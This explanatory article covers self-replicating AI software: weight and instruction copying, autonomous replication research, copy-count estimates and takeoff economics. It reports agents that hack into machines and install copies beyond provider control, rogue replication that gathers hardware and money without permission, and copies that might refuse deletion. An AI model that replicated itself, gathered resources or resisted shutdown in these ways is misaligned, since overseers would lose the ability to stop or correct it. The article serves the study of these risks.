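# Self-replicating AI software: how copying changes AI takeoff and resource acquisition

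## What is copied when an AI copies itself

An AI system self-replicates when it sets up a working copy of itself, or of another model that carries on its task, on other hardware. Because an AI system is software, people can copy it in minutes and run it on any suitable hardware, and a system that can operate computers could in principle make the copy without them. Such copying is central to two debates about AI risk, over how fast AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it and whether a program with no body could gather enough hardware and money to be dangerous. In both debates, much depends on what a copy consists of, what it needs in order to run, and who can turn it off.

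### Weights, inference and agents

A language model such as Claude or GPT is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts text well, which for a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less computation. The software turns the input text into numbers, combines them with the weights, and calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Inference does not change the weights. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can therefore run the model with all its abilities, in as many simultaneous copies (instances) as the hardware allows.

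The file's size depends on the number of weights, each of which usually takes two bytes. Qwen3.6-27B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 27 billion weights, so its file is about 54 gigabytes. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download the file, and users often compress such models by storing each weight less precisely. On Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, neroued's *Qwen3.6-27B for NInfer* offers the model as a single file of 17.5 gigabytes. Another page there, *Qwen3.6 27B i1 GGUF*, lists versions as small as 7.2 gigabytes and labels the smallest "for the desperate", because heavy compression degrades the output.

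The leading AI companies do not publish the sizes of their best models, but *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, conservatively estimates a large one at 500 billion weights, or one terabyte. At one gigabit per second, the 17.5-gigabyte file would transfer in under two and a half minutes and the one-terabyte file in a little over two hours. A home connection uploading at 10 megabits per second would take about four hours for the smaller file and nine days for the larger.

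After the file is copied, the model's weights must fit into the memory of the chips that run it. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.6-27B on one A100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a Qwen model with 122 billion weights on two of the newer H100 chips. A one-terabyte model would need at least thirteen 80-gigabyte chips just to hold it. Although storing another copy of a model costs almost nothing, running one takes an additional share of compute, meaning computing hardware and the calculations it can perform in a given time.

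A model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a surrounding program, and the two together are an agent. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) describe the usual design, in which a program they call scaffolding sends the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model writes some reasoning and then an action, such as a command to run on a computer. The program carries out the action, adds it and its result to the text, and sends the full text back to the model for the next step. The model retains nothing between steps, so the agent's memory consists of this growing text and any notes saved to files. Two agents that run on the same weights differ only in their text and their tools.

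### Three things called self-replication

An AI agent has several parts, so "copying itself" can mean several things. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses the strictest definition, which requires the agent to deploy a complete, working replica on other machines without human supervision, reproducing its weights, application code and runtime environment. Other researchers use the term more loosely, for cases that depend on quite different things.

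| | What reaches the new machine | What the copy depends on | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Weights, inference software, scaffolding and instructions | A machine with enough chip memory | Whoever controls that machine |
| Copying the instructions | Text files of about 50 kilobytes, plus freely available scaffolding | An ordinary server and access to a model | The server's host or the model's provider |
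| Installing another model | An open-weight model with the first agent's instructions | A machine with enough chip memory | Whoever controls that machine |

Air and colleagues point out that once an agent has finished transferring its weights, the copy has no external dependencies, so stopping the spread means disabling every copy. No company can revoke the copy's access to a model, because the model is on the same machine. The copy still needs that machine, with its electricity and network connection, so the owner can stop the copy by switching off the server, provided the owner knows what is running there. If the model is open-weight, the file does not have to come from the parent, and in some of their runs the agent downloaded the same weights from Hugging Face instead, with the same result.

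Copying the weights is much harder when the model is hosted, meaning that users reach it only through the provider's servers. An agent built on such a model exchanges text with it and has no access to the weights file, but it can copy everything else. *Personality Self-Replicators* illustrates this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that became popular early in 2026. A few text files, totaling about 50 kilobytes, set out an OpenClaw agent's character and aims. Accumulated notes and history might bring the total to a megabyte, still a millionth of the size of the one-terabyte model. In the post's harmless example, a user tells her agent to copy itself to a cloud service where she has an account. While she sleeps, it rents a server, transfers the files and starts a second instance. Both instances then send their requests to the same hosted model.

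A copy of this sort is cheap because the server needs no special chips, but it depends on other companies. The hosting company can close the server, the model provider can refuse the requests, and a payment company can cut off the funds. The provider's refusal is the easiest to get around, because the text files would work with any sufficiently capable model, including an open-weight one that no provider controls. *Personality Self-Replicators* concludes that this threat will probably arrive sooner than the copying of weights and do less harm. It compares the threat to computer viruses, which cause a great deal of expense and trouble without endangering civilisation. The post acknowledges that the UK's AI Security Institute had described the same case in 2025.

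Finally, an agent can install a different model to carry on its task. Air and colleagues tested this with Claude and GPT agents, which could not transfer their own weights. The agents had to install the 122-billion-weight Qwen model on the target machine, together with the program and instructions to run it. Anthropic or OpenAI could have cut off the original agent at any time, but not the Qwen model it had installed.

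Whether to call this self-replication is debatable, and it does not qualify under the strict definition. The distinction hardly matters to anyone trying to stop the activity, since a self-sufficient system with the same instructions is running either way. But it matters a great deal for judging how far the system could spread, because any further copying depends on the abilities of the installed model, Qwen, rather than those of Claude. Air and colleagues therefore treat these runs as an estimate of what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up with the leading hosted ones.

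### Replication, ordinary copying and self-improvement

Developers copy models all the time. When demand rises, a provider starts more instances on more servers, and a popular model may run in many thousands of copies at once. This is technically the same operation as self-replication, but the two differ in who does the copying and who remains in control. In ordinary deployment, the provider's staff, or automatic systems they set up, decide how many copies to run and can stop any of them.

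The boundary is not perfectly sharp. In one test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, an agent has to balance the load on a set of AI servers, and starting another instance of itself may simply be a way to do that. An agent can also replicate because a person told it to, as in the OpenClaw example, or because a criminal released it for that purpose. The "self" in "self-replication" means that the agent does the copying, regardless of who wanted it done. Researchers distinguish capability, what a system can do when asked, from propensity, what it tends to do unasked. The narrower term "rogue replication" covers self-replication by agents that no human controls.

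Self-improvement is a different process again, because it produces a better model, not just another one. The distinction goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the logic of self-reproducing machines in the 1940s. His September 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, starts from a puzzle. A machine that builds another machine seems to need a complete description of the product and the equipment to follow it, so one would expect every product to be simpler than its maker. Yet living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and over evolutionary time they have become more complex.

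Von Neumann's solution was an imaginary machine that floats in a reservoir of spare parts and has three components. A constructor, A, builds whatever an instruction describes. A copier, B, duplicates any instruction. A controller, C, first has A build the described machine, then has B copy the instruction, inserts the copy into the new machine and releases it. If the instruction describes A, B and C themselves, the machine builds a second set of all three and gives it a copy of the instruction, so the offspring can reproduce too. The machine uses the instruction twice, once as a recipe to follow and once as a string of marks to duplicate. The instruction therefore never has to contain a description of itself, which avoids an infinite regress. Von Neumann likened the instruction to a gene, five years before biologists worked out the structure of DNA.

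A weights file is used in the same two ways. The agent can copy it as a string of bytes without understanding what the numbers do, and software on the new machine then uses those numbers to run the model. But an AI copy gets much more from its surroundings than von Neumann's machine did. In lectures from 1949, which Arthur Burks edited and published in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann warned that a theorist who chooses elementary parts that are too large has defined the problem away. Software reproduces easily because the "parts" it needs are entire working computers, which people have already manufactured and installed and keep supplied with power.

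In the same lectures, von Neumann distinguished between machines that build their equals and machines that build something more complex. He conjectured that there is a critical size, which he guessed at millions of simple parts. Machines below that size can build only machines simpler than themselves, while above it the process could become "explosive", with each machine producing others of greater complexity and potential. Copying weights falls between these cases because each copy has exactly the original's abilities. A thousand copies can do more work than one, but greater individual capability has to come from something else, such as further training, better scaffolding or a newly designed successor. The copies might supply the labour for that, in which case replication would contribute to self-improvement.

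### From worms to "autonomous replication and adaptation"

Self-replicating software existed well before language models. Computer worms, for example, are programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, cites the Morris worm of 1988 as a forerunner when it discusses whether GPT-4 could "autonomously replicate" and gather resources. OpenAI had asked the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research organisation, to look into this before the model's release.

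Later in 2023 the centre's evaluations team, which has since become the independent organisation METR, named the idea autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), the term still in use. Kinniment and colleagues defined ARA as an agent's ability to do four things without help: earn money, legally or through crime; use that money or its other resources to get more compute; install its weights and scaffolding on more machines and improve itself; and notice when an approach is failing and switch to another. Their 2023 agents completed only the easiest of twelve test tasks.

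This definition is broader than self-replication. An agent that can copy its weights to a server, but cannot pay for the next server or recover from a failed attempt, can replicate but is not capable of ARA. The definition does not require a system to be able to steal its own weights from its developer, because Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still hold if someone leaked or stole the file, which would remove the hardest barrier. They were concerned with what might follow over years of running time and "thousands or millions of copies", which could use their resources to make more copies or train more advanced successors. How much ability would make this a serious danger remained unsettled. A member of the team proposed a more concrete threshold in *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, but offered it as closer to a talk at a lab meeting than an official position.

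AI companies adopted the concept but have since given it less weight. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what a model can do, originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger a stricter level of protection. The 2024 version made it a "checkpoint" that does not by itself require that level, and the 2026 version removed it from the thresholds for that level. OpenAI moved it from the risks it tracks to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release.

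Two questions remain, and they concern different kinds of copying. The first is how much copying speeds up takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Once a single model can do the work of a skilled researcher, its developer can run as many copies as the available compute allows, so this question arises even if no AI system ever copies itself. The second is whether an AI system that can set up its own copies could acquire hardware, money and influence that nobody granted it, and keep them when people try to take them back.

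## How software copies differ from biological offspring

Both questions draw on an argument, older than language models, that a population of software minds could grow far faster than a population of people because each new member starts out fully trained. *If Uploads Come First*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1994), made this argument about "uploads", hypothetical computer models of particular human brains. An upload would think and act like the person whose brain was scanned, with the same ambitions and fears. A language model isn't modeled on a particular person's brain, so the parts of this early literature that depend on human motives may not apply to it, though those that depend only on copying still do.

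### Workers who need no upbringing

Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would know contract law as well as she does, so it could earn a lawyer's wage as soon as it found clients. If that wage covers the copy's hardware and a life she considers worth living, she has reason to agree. If the wage more than covers these, the copy could borrow the money for its hardware and repay the loan. The same reasoning applies to each further copy until the growing number of lawyers pushes the wage down to the least that some upload will accept. This would take only a few willing uploads, and Hanson expected copies of a single person to make up a large fraction of the profession. The pace would depend on loans, laws and hardware production, rather than on the decades it takes to raise and educate a lawyer.

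In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025), the research group Epoch AI compared the cost of using OpenAI's GPT-5 with an engineer's pay. It estimated that a software task that takes an engineer an hour, and costs $50 to $100 in pay, would cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5, provided the model can do the task at all.

A child takes much longer than a software copy to become productive. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) counted nine months of gestation and then close to two or three decades before productive work, with an average cost of $216,000 to $252,000 for the first 18 years in the United States. The philosopher Nick Bostrom added in *Superintelligence* (2014) that children remember nothing of what their parents learned, in a passage AI Impacts reprints as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. A factory-built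 robot falls between a child and a software copy, because its software can be copied from a trained model and needs no schooling, but somebody has to make, assemble and deliver each body.

| | Child | Factory-built robot | Copy of a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to maturity | About two to three decades | As long as it takes to build and deliver the body | Minutes to hours, if hardware is free |
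| Skill at the start | None of the parents' learning | Whatever its software can do | Everything in the weights, plus any copied notes |
| Cost of one more | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Parts, energy and factory time | Almost nothing to store, then a share of compute |
| Goals | The child's own | Set by its software and instructions | Same weights, but possibly different instructions |
| Passing on what it learns | Years of teaching | A software update | Shared notes, or further training and new weights |
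| Backup | None | Software only | Weights and notes |
| What death destroys | The whole person | The body and any unsaved data | Whatever the copy had not saved |

The low cost in the last column applies only from the second copy onwards, because someone must first pay for the training run. Hanson compared this to the software business, where a company spends heavily on the first copy and then sells each additional one for well above what it costs to produce.

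### Saved states, shared learning and death

Hanson treated copying mainly as a way to get more workers. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, pointed out that being able to save, restore and delete minds would also make each worker more productive. People work well for a while and then tire, lose focus or get bored. An employer could save an emulation (Shulman's word for an upload) at its best moment, run a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take under an hour. An employer could also teach thousands or millions of copies of one mind by different methods, test them, start the next round from the best one and delete the others.

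Every new conversation with a language model starts from the same unchanged weights, so fatigue does not build up from one task to the next. But unchanging weights make it harder for copies to learn from one another. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program periodically synchronising their databases so that each would know everything any of them had learned in the previous hour. A running copy of a language model holds what it has learned only as text. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, each about three-quarters of a word. At 10 tokens a second, one copy writes 36,000 tokens an hour, and a billion copies write 36 trillion.

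No copy could read that much. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the models' limit as one million tokens of text at once. The larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was trained on 33 trillion tokens in its main phase of training. The copies would have to select and summarise what they pass on, much as people do, though they would read one another's notes quickly and with the same background knowledge. The alternative is to train the model further on the copies' records and distribute the new weights. Every copy then gains the skill at once, but the extra training takes time and compute. Sotala proposed an intermediate approach in which minds share single skills as modules. This works only to the extent that a skill can be separated from the rest of the mind.

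If an upload with a recent backup were destroyed, it would lose only its experiences since the backup. Hanson expected evolution to favour uploads who regarded this as little worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much. Shulman considered an extreme case with two nuclear powers, one populated by individuals who care about their own survival and the other by "superorganisms", groups of copies whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the group. Either side could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's own population. That would be a catastrophe for the individuals, but the superorganisms could replace their losses as soon as they had built new hardware, so the threat of retaliation would deter them much less. Part of this applies even to a language model that has no attitude to deletion. If it pursues a task through many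 copies, ending one loses only that copy's unsaved work.

### How many copies one training cluster can run

The chips that train a model can also run it, so a developer that has just finished training already has the hardware to run many copies.

Let N be the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. To process one token, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total. This forward pass takes two operations per weight, or 2N per token. Training also needs a backward pass to work out how to adjust the weights. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open-weight coding model, explains that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, because the computer has to calculate the effect of changing both the weights and the inputs. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token and 6ND in total, the same approximation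 as in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

If training lasted T seconds, the cluster performed 6ND ÷ T operations a second. Running the model costs 2N per token, so the same cluster can process

(6ND ÷ T) ÷ 2N = 3D ÷ T tokens a second.

The size of the model cancels out because a larger model takes more compute to run, but its developer also needed a proportionally larger cluster to train it in the same time. This also holds for models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. Its N is 49 billion in both training and inference.

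If D is 30 trillion tokens, slightly less than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion, and T is 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, then 3D/T is about 10.4 million tokens a second. At 10 tokens a second per copy, the cluster could run about a million copies at once.

Ten tokens a second is a fairly generous allowance for one person's thinking. *Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post, gives average human typing speed as 1.2 tokens a second and reading speed as 5.3. Epoch AI estimated that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which is 8.3 tokens a second.

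The formula also reproduces an earlier estimate by the researcher Tom Davidson. According to *Counting AGIs*, he calculated that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 on the compute used to train it. His assumptions imply that training used 10 trillion tokens and took 115 days.

| Model | Training tokens | Training time | Tokens a second | Copies at 10 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
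| GPT-3 | 0.3 trillion | 35 days | 0.3 million | 30,000 |
| GPT-4, on Davidson's assumptions | 10 trillion | 115 days | 3 million | 300,000 |
| The case above | 30 trillion | 100 days | 10 million | 1 million |

The number of copies has grown because developers have trained on more data. Longer training reduces the number, because a developer who takes more time over the same job needs a smaller cluster. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and expects it to stop growing at around nine months, when developers would do better to wait for better chips and methods. Training on the same 30 trillion tokens over 270 days would imply about 390,000 copies.

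### What the estimate leaves out

The formula counts copies from arithmetic alone and leaves out memory. Copies on the same server can share one set of loaded weights, but each needs its own working memory for the text it has read so far. Chips often sit idle while waiting for weights and working memory to reach their circuits. Epoch AI assumed that inference achieves only 5 to 30 per cent of a chip's theoretical speed. A cluster that reached 40 per cent during training and 10 per cent during inference would run a quarter of the copies that the formula gives.

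Long texts also require more computation per token. For each new token, a standard language model compares that token with all the earlier ones, and the 2N figure omits this work. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives the total computation per token as 2N plus twice the product of the number of layers, the length of the text and the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model). For a model of the usual proportions, the second term equals the first when the text's length in tokens is twelve times the width, which is 96,000 tokens for a width of 8,000. At a million tokens, the second term would be about ten times the first, and the number of copies would fall from a million to about 90,000. Engineers have considerably reduced the computation that long texts require. At a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the computation per token and 10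 per cent of the working memory that the company's previous model needed.

Reinforcement learning raises the estimate. In this later stage of training, the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. This uses compute without adding to D, so a developer who fits both stages into the same 100 days needs a larger cluster than the formula implies. If reinforcement learning took as much compute as the first stage, the cluster could run two million copies.

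The largest uncertainty is how many tokens a copy needs to match a person. Current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a set of METR's software tasks, which Epoch AI treated as equivalent to an hour of human work. A copy running at 10 tokens a second would write only 36,000 tokens in an hour. The example cluster produces 900 billion tokens a day. At Epoch AI's rates, that would equal the work of between 110,000 and 1.1 million people on eight-hour days, and only on tasks that the model can complete. *Counting AGIs* also considers a model that needs a thousand times as many tokens as a person, in which case a million copies would do the work of a thousand people.

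A developer may also own much more hardware than it used for one training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, about twenty times the output of the example cluster. Epoch converted this into 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to about 300 million. The range is wide partly because the result depends heavily on the conversion method. A conversion based on human thinking speed gave 80 million workers, one based on the METR tasks gave 2.4 to 24 million, and dividing OpenAI's compute by a common estimate of the brain's processing power gave about 100,000.

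Forecasts for the next generation of clusters are higher. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that by about 2027 the resources used to train a model could run millions of copies of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6 per cent of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. That figure assumes large efficiency gains before then.

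### Why Karnofsky's number is a thousand times larger

Holden Karnofsky used the same reasoning in 2022 to estimate a much larger population. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on the blog Cold Takes, assumes that the first AI system able to do any remote worker's job would take 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The compute used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for a year each. Karnofsky put that number of copies at 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He concluded that such systems could threaten civilisation through numbers alone, even if none of them was cleverer than a capable person.

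The example cluster runs a million copies for 100 days, equivalent to about 285,000 copies for a year. That is roughly a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure, and the difference comes entirely from the amount of training data. A model that uses 10¹⁴ operations a second to produce 10 tokens a second uses 10¹³ operations per token, which implies 5 trillion active weights. Training such a model with 10³⁰ operations would take about 33,000 trillion tokens, a thousand times what DeepSeek used.

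*Counting AGIs* extends a projection by Epoch AI and estimates that the largest feasible training run will be about 10³⁰ operations in 2034. But the developer could instead use that compute to train a larger model, which would need more compute to run. Davidson's calculation for GPT-4 used a rule that sets D at about 20 times N. Under that rule, 10³⁰ operations would train a model with about 90 trillion weights, and the same compute could run only about 17 million copies for a year. Developers now often use much more data than the rule prescribes because this reduces the compute needed to run the finished model, so the true figure could fall between the two estimates.

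Karnofsky's argument requires enough copies to rival humanity in number, which a million would not do. A million copies would still outnumber the staff of most companies. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together employ around 10,000 people, so even after the thousandfold reduction, the copies could have a large effect on AI research.

### Shared faults, rival copies and scarce hardware

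A million copies are less useful than a million different experts because the copies have the same gaps and make the same mistakes. Hanson noted that a large family of copies would lack diversity of thought and might do poorly in creative trades, but standardised workers could build a reputation more easily in a field like contract law.

Correlated errors can limit how much accuracy copies gain by pooling their estimates. Suppose that n copies estimate the same quantity, with errors of equal spread, and that any two errors have correlation ρ (zero if they are unrelated, one if they are identical). The average of their estimates is as accurate as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. As n grows, this number approaches 1 ÷ ρ. If the correlation is 0.2, averaging the estimates of a million copies is no more accurate than averaging five independent estimates.

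The formula applies only when the copies work on the same question. A million copies can still complete a million separate tasks, though a flaw that spoils one task will tend to spoil every similar one. The copies' output varies somewhat because the software picks each token partly at random and different copies get different instructions, but this variation can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Shared faults therefore limit copies most when they check one another's work or look for ideas that one copy would miss. These faults also help people who test or attack the system, since a weakness in one copy probably exists in all of them.

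It is less clear whether copies would cooperate. Bostrom described a "copy clan" of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, which would avoid the conflicts of purpose that hamper human organisations. But identical minds do not always have a common goal. Two copies of someone who wants to cure malaria share a goal, but two copies of someone who wants to be rich are rivals, because each wants the money for itself. Sotala therefore limited the case for perfect cooperation to minds without self-interest, and acknowledged that uploads might cooperate no better than people do now. Hanson thought that some copy families would be very loyal and that others "might fight constantly".

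Shulman argued that competition would favour loyal copies. Some people already accept losing one copy as long as others survive, and an employer could choose to copy them. Even someone who cared only about her own future selves would have reason to train her copies to care about each other, since she would care about all of them. Deleting each copy after a short period and restarting from the saved state would stop its values from drifting. Groups that accepted these practices would be more productive and could outbid others for hardware.

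A weakness of this scheme is that it relies on copies still accepting deletion when the time comes. The copies whose values have drifted furthest are the most likely to refuse, so the group would need a way to enforce deletion.

Copies of a language model can have the same weights but conflicting instructions. A company might use one copy to negotiate for a buyer while another copy negotiates for the seller. Sharing weights is therefore not enough to make ordinary copies form a clan. Training would also have to instil a goal strong enough to override what each copy's user wants. If training did this by accident, every copy would have the goal from the start, and their cooperation would come from that shared fault. They would not need to recruit one another, but they would still have to find a way to act together. Hanson, Shulman, Sotala and Bostrom all argued from theory, before there were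 capable language models on which to test their ideas.

The simplest objection is that copying a file creates no chips, and Sotala accepted that available hardware would be the main limit on a population of digital minds. This limit mostly does not apply to the first wave of copies, because they can run on the existing training cluster, although chips running copies cannot train the next model at the same time. Sotala also described a "hardware overhang", in which the hardware for digital minds is ready long before the software, so there is far more of it than the first such minds need.

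Beyond that point, growth depends on chip production. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, or doubling about every nine months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers' models. A developer could rent some of the rest, but an AI system acting without permission would have to obtain it in some other way. Speeding up chip production would be hard, since capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. A population of copies could expand within hours or days to fill whatever hardware it had access to, but after that it could grow only as fast as it gained more chips or reduced the computing power each copy needed.

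## What copying does to the speed of AI takeoff

Growth models usually assume that the supply of labour can't be increased at will. A country can use this year's output to build more machines, but its supply of workers depends on births, which respond slowly to demand, if at all. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson worked out what happens in a standard growth model when workers can be built too.

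### Labour that money can buy

In Hanson's model, output depends on general technology, labour, computers and all other capital. Each input's share measures how strongly output responds to it. In his example, labour has a share of 0.25, so 1 per cent more labour raises output by 0.25 per cent. Computers have a share of 0.02 and other capital has a share of 0.5.

Total labour is the number of human workers plus the number of machines that can replace them. While computers are expensive, nobody builds these machines, and wages rise with output per person. Once such a machine can earn back its cost, investors keep building more until they earn no better return on them than on other computers. Wages then fall with the price of computers, and people can still grow richer only if they own some of the capital.

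The economy's steady growth rate is

The economy's growth rate equals (technology growth + labour share × population growth + computer share × yearly fall in computer prices) ÷ (1 − capital share − computer share).

Hanson assumed that technology improves by 1 per cent a year, the population grows by 1.5 per cent a year, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35 per cent a year. Without machine workers, the numerator of the growth formula is about 2.1 per cent and the denominator is 0.48, so the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year. With machine workers, labour's share of 0.25 moves from people to computers. The numerator rises to about 10.4 per cent because a quarter of production now depends on computers, which get much cheaper every year. The denominator falls to 0.23 because the economy can now expand a larger share of its inputs by reinvesting its output.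 Growth rises to 45 per cent a year, and output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

Some jobs might stay with people, for instance because customers like being served by a human. If those jobs kept a share of 0.05, output would double every 27 months. Hanson also assumed that new machines appear instantly and never wear out, which overstates the growth rate.

He also thought his estimate was conservative because the basic model assumes technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the economy does. In a variant where technology improves with production experience, reducing output's dependence on people from 0.25 to 0.241, and shifting the difference to machines, cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, the model has no steady growth rate, and growth keeps accelerating.

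An economy-wide loop of this kind has to include mines, factories and power stations. The current debate about takeoff concerns a shorter loop inside AI companies, where copies of a model develop better software for running and training models.

### When copies do the research

Let A be the level of software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a given chip. If a new method lets the same chips run twice as many copies of equal ability, A has doubled. Let C be the compute that runs the copies. The amount of research labour is then C × A, and a common model gives the growth rate of software as

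g = (CA)^λ × A^(−β).

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers in parallel speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling the labour raises the pace by only 41 per cent, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the pace that a fixed amount of labour can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β.

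Splitting the first term into C^λ × A^λ and combining the powers of A gives

g = C^λ × A^(λ−β).

If C is fixed, only the second factor changes, and each doubling of A multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(λ−β). Progress therefore speeds up only if λ exceeds β. With human researchers, the labour term does not contain A, so the exponent on A is −β and progress slows unless the company keeps hiring. Copying adds λ to the exponent because better software also means more researchers.

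The table shows how long successive doublings of software take when λ is 0.5, compute is fixed and the first doubling takes a year.

| β | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12 months | 7 months | 3 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 21 months | 42 months |

In the top row, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take less than eight years in total, which is why economists call this case explosive. Real software has some maximum efficiency, so the doublings would eventually stop.

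Takeoff could still be fast if λ were smaller than β. Suppose a developer replaces 10,000 staff with a million copies that can do everything the staff did. With λ at 0.5, this hundredfold increase in labour immediately makes research ten times faster. If β is 0.7, research then slows, but software would have to improve 100,000-fold before research was back to its original speed. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) therefore models the size of the initial jump and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, as well as the returns to research.

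Compute also grows. If λ is 0.5, β is 0.7 and a company's human staff grows 2.5-fold a year, its software eventually improves about 1.9-fold a year. If copies do the research instead and their compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the software eventually improves nearly tenfold a year. The threshold separates growth that sustains itself on fixed hardware from growth that needs more chips, and both can be much faster than today's.

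### Estimates on both sides of the threshold

Only the ratio of λ to β matters for the threshold, so researchers do not need to measure them separately. When progress is steady, λ ÷ β equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. A ratio above 1 means each doubling of total research effort more than doubles efficiency.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues from such data that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a new estimate and compares it with earlier ones.

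| Evidence | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI efficiency against staff growth (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, another study | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Efficiency trends against research inputs (Eth and Davidson) | None given | 1–4 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend below it. Tadepalli's own figure is based on efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year and staff at the leading laboratories growing about 2.4-fold. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten, so the ratio could easily be above or below 1.

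All these figures come from human researchers, and λ may be different for copies. Their shared faults would lower it, but how quickly they read one another's notes would raise it.

Tadepalli's more basic objection is that the simple equation lets enough weak researchers replace a strong one. Nobody believes that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore divides research into many tasks, all necessary, and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is the amount of work a chip can do on tasks that AI already performs, and capability is the share of tasks that AI can perform.

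Sustained acceleration on fixed compute requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the copies finish their own tasks quickly and then wait for people to finish the rest. Improving only capability spreads a fixed number of copies over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli measured capability with METR's "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates around 60 per cent of the work that previously only people could do. This gives a ratio of 3.45 for capability, far above the threshold of 1. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs, though Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. The more robust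 result is that efficiency had the lower ratio in 80 per cent of cases, so the likely limit is how fast efficiency gains let the same chips run more copies.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reached a less favourable answer by examining how much today's models add to research. They measured the models' ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Making training 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. They assumed training efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort, a ratio of 1. On that assumption, the loop sustains itself only if those 6.5 points make research 2.7 times as productive, or about 15 per cent more productive per point.

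Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues consider that too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9 per cent per point. At that rate, software that was 2.7 times as efficient would make research about 1.8 times as productive.

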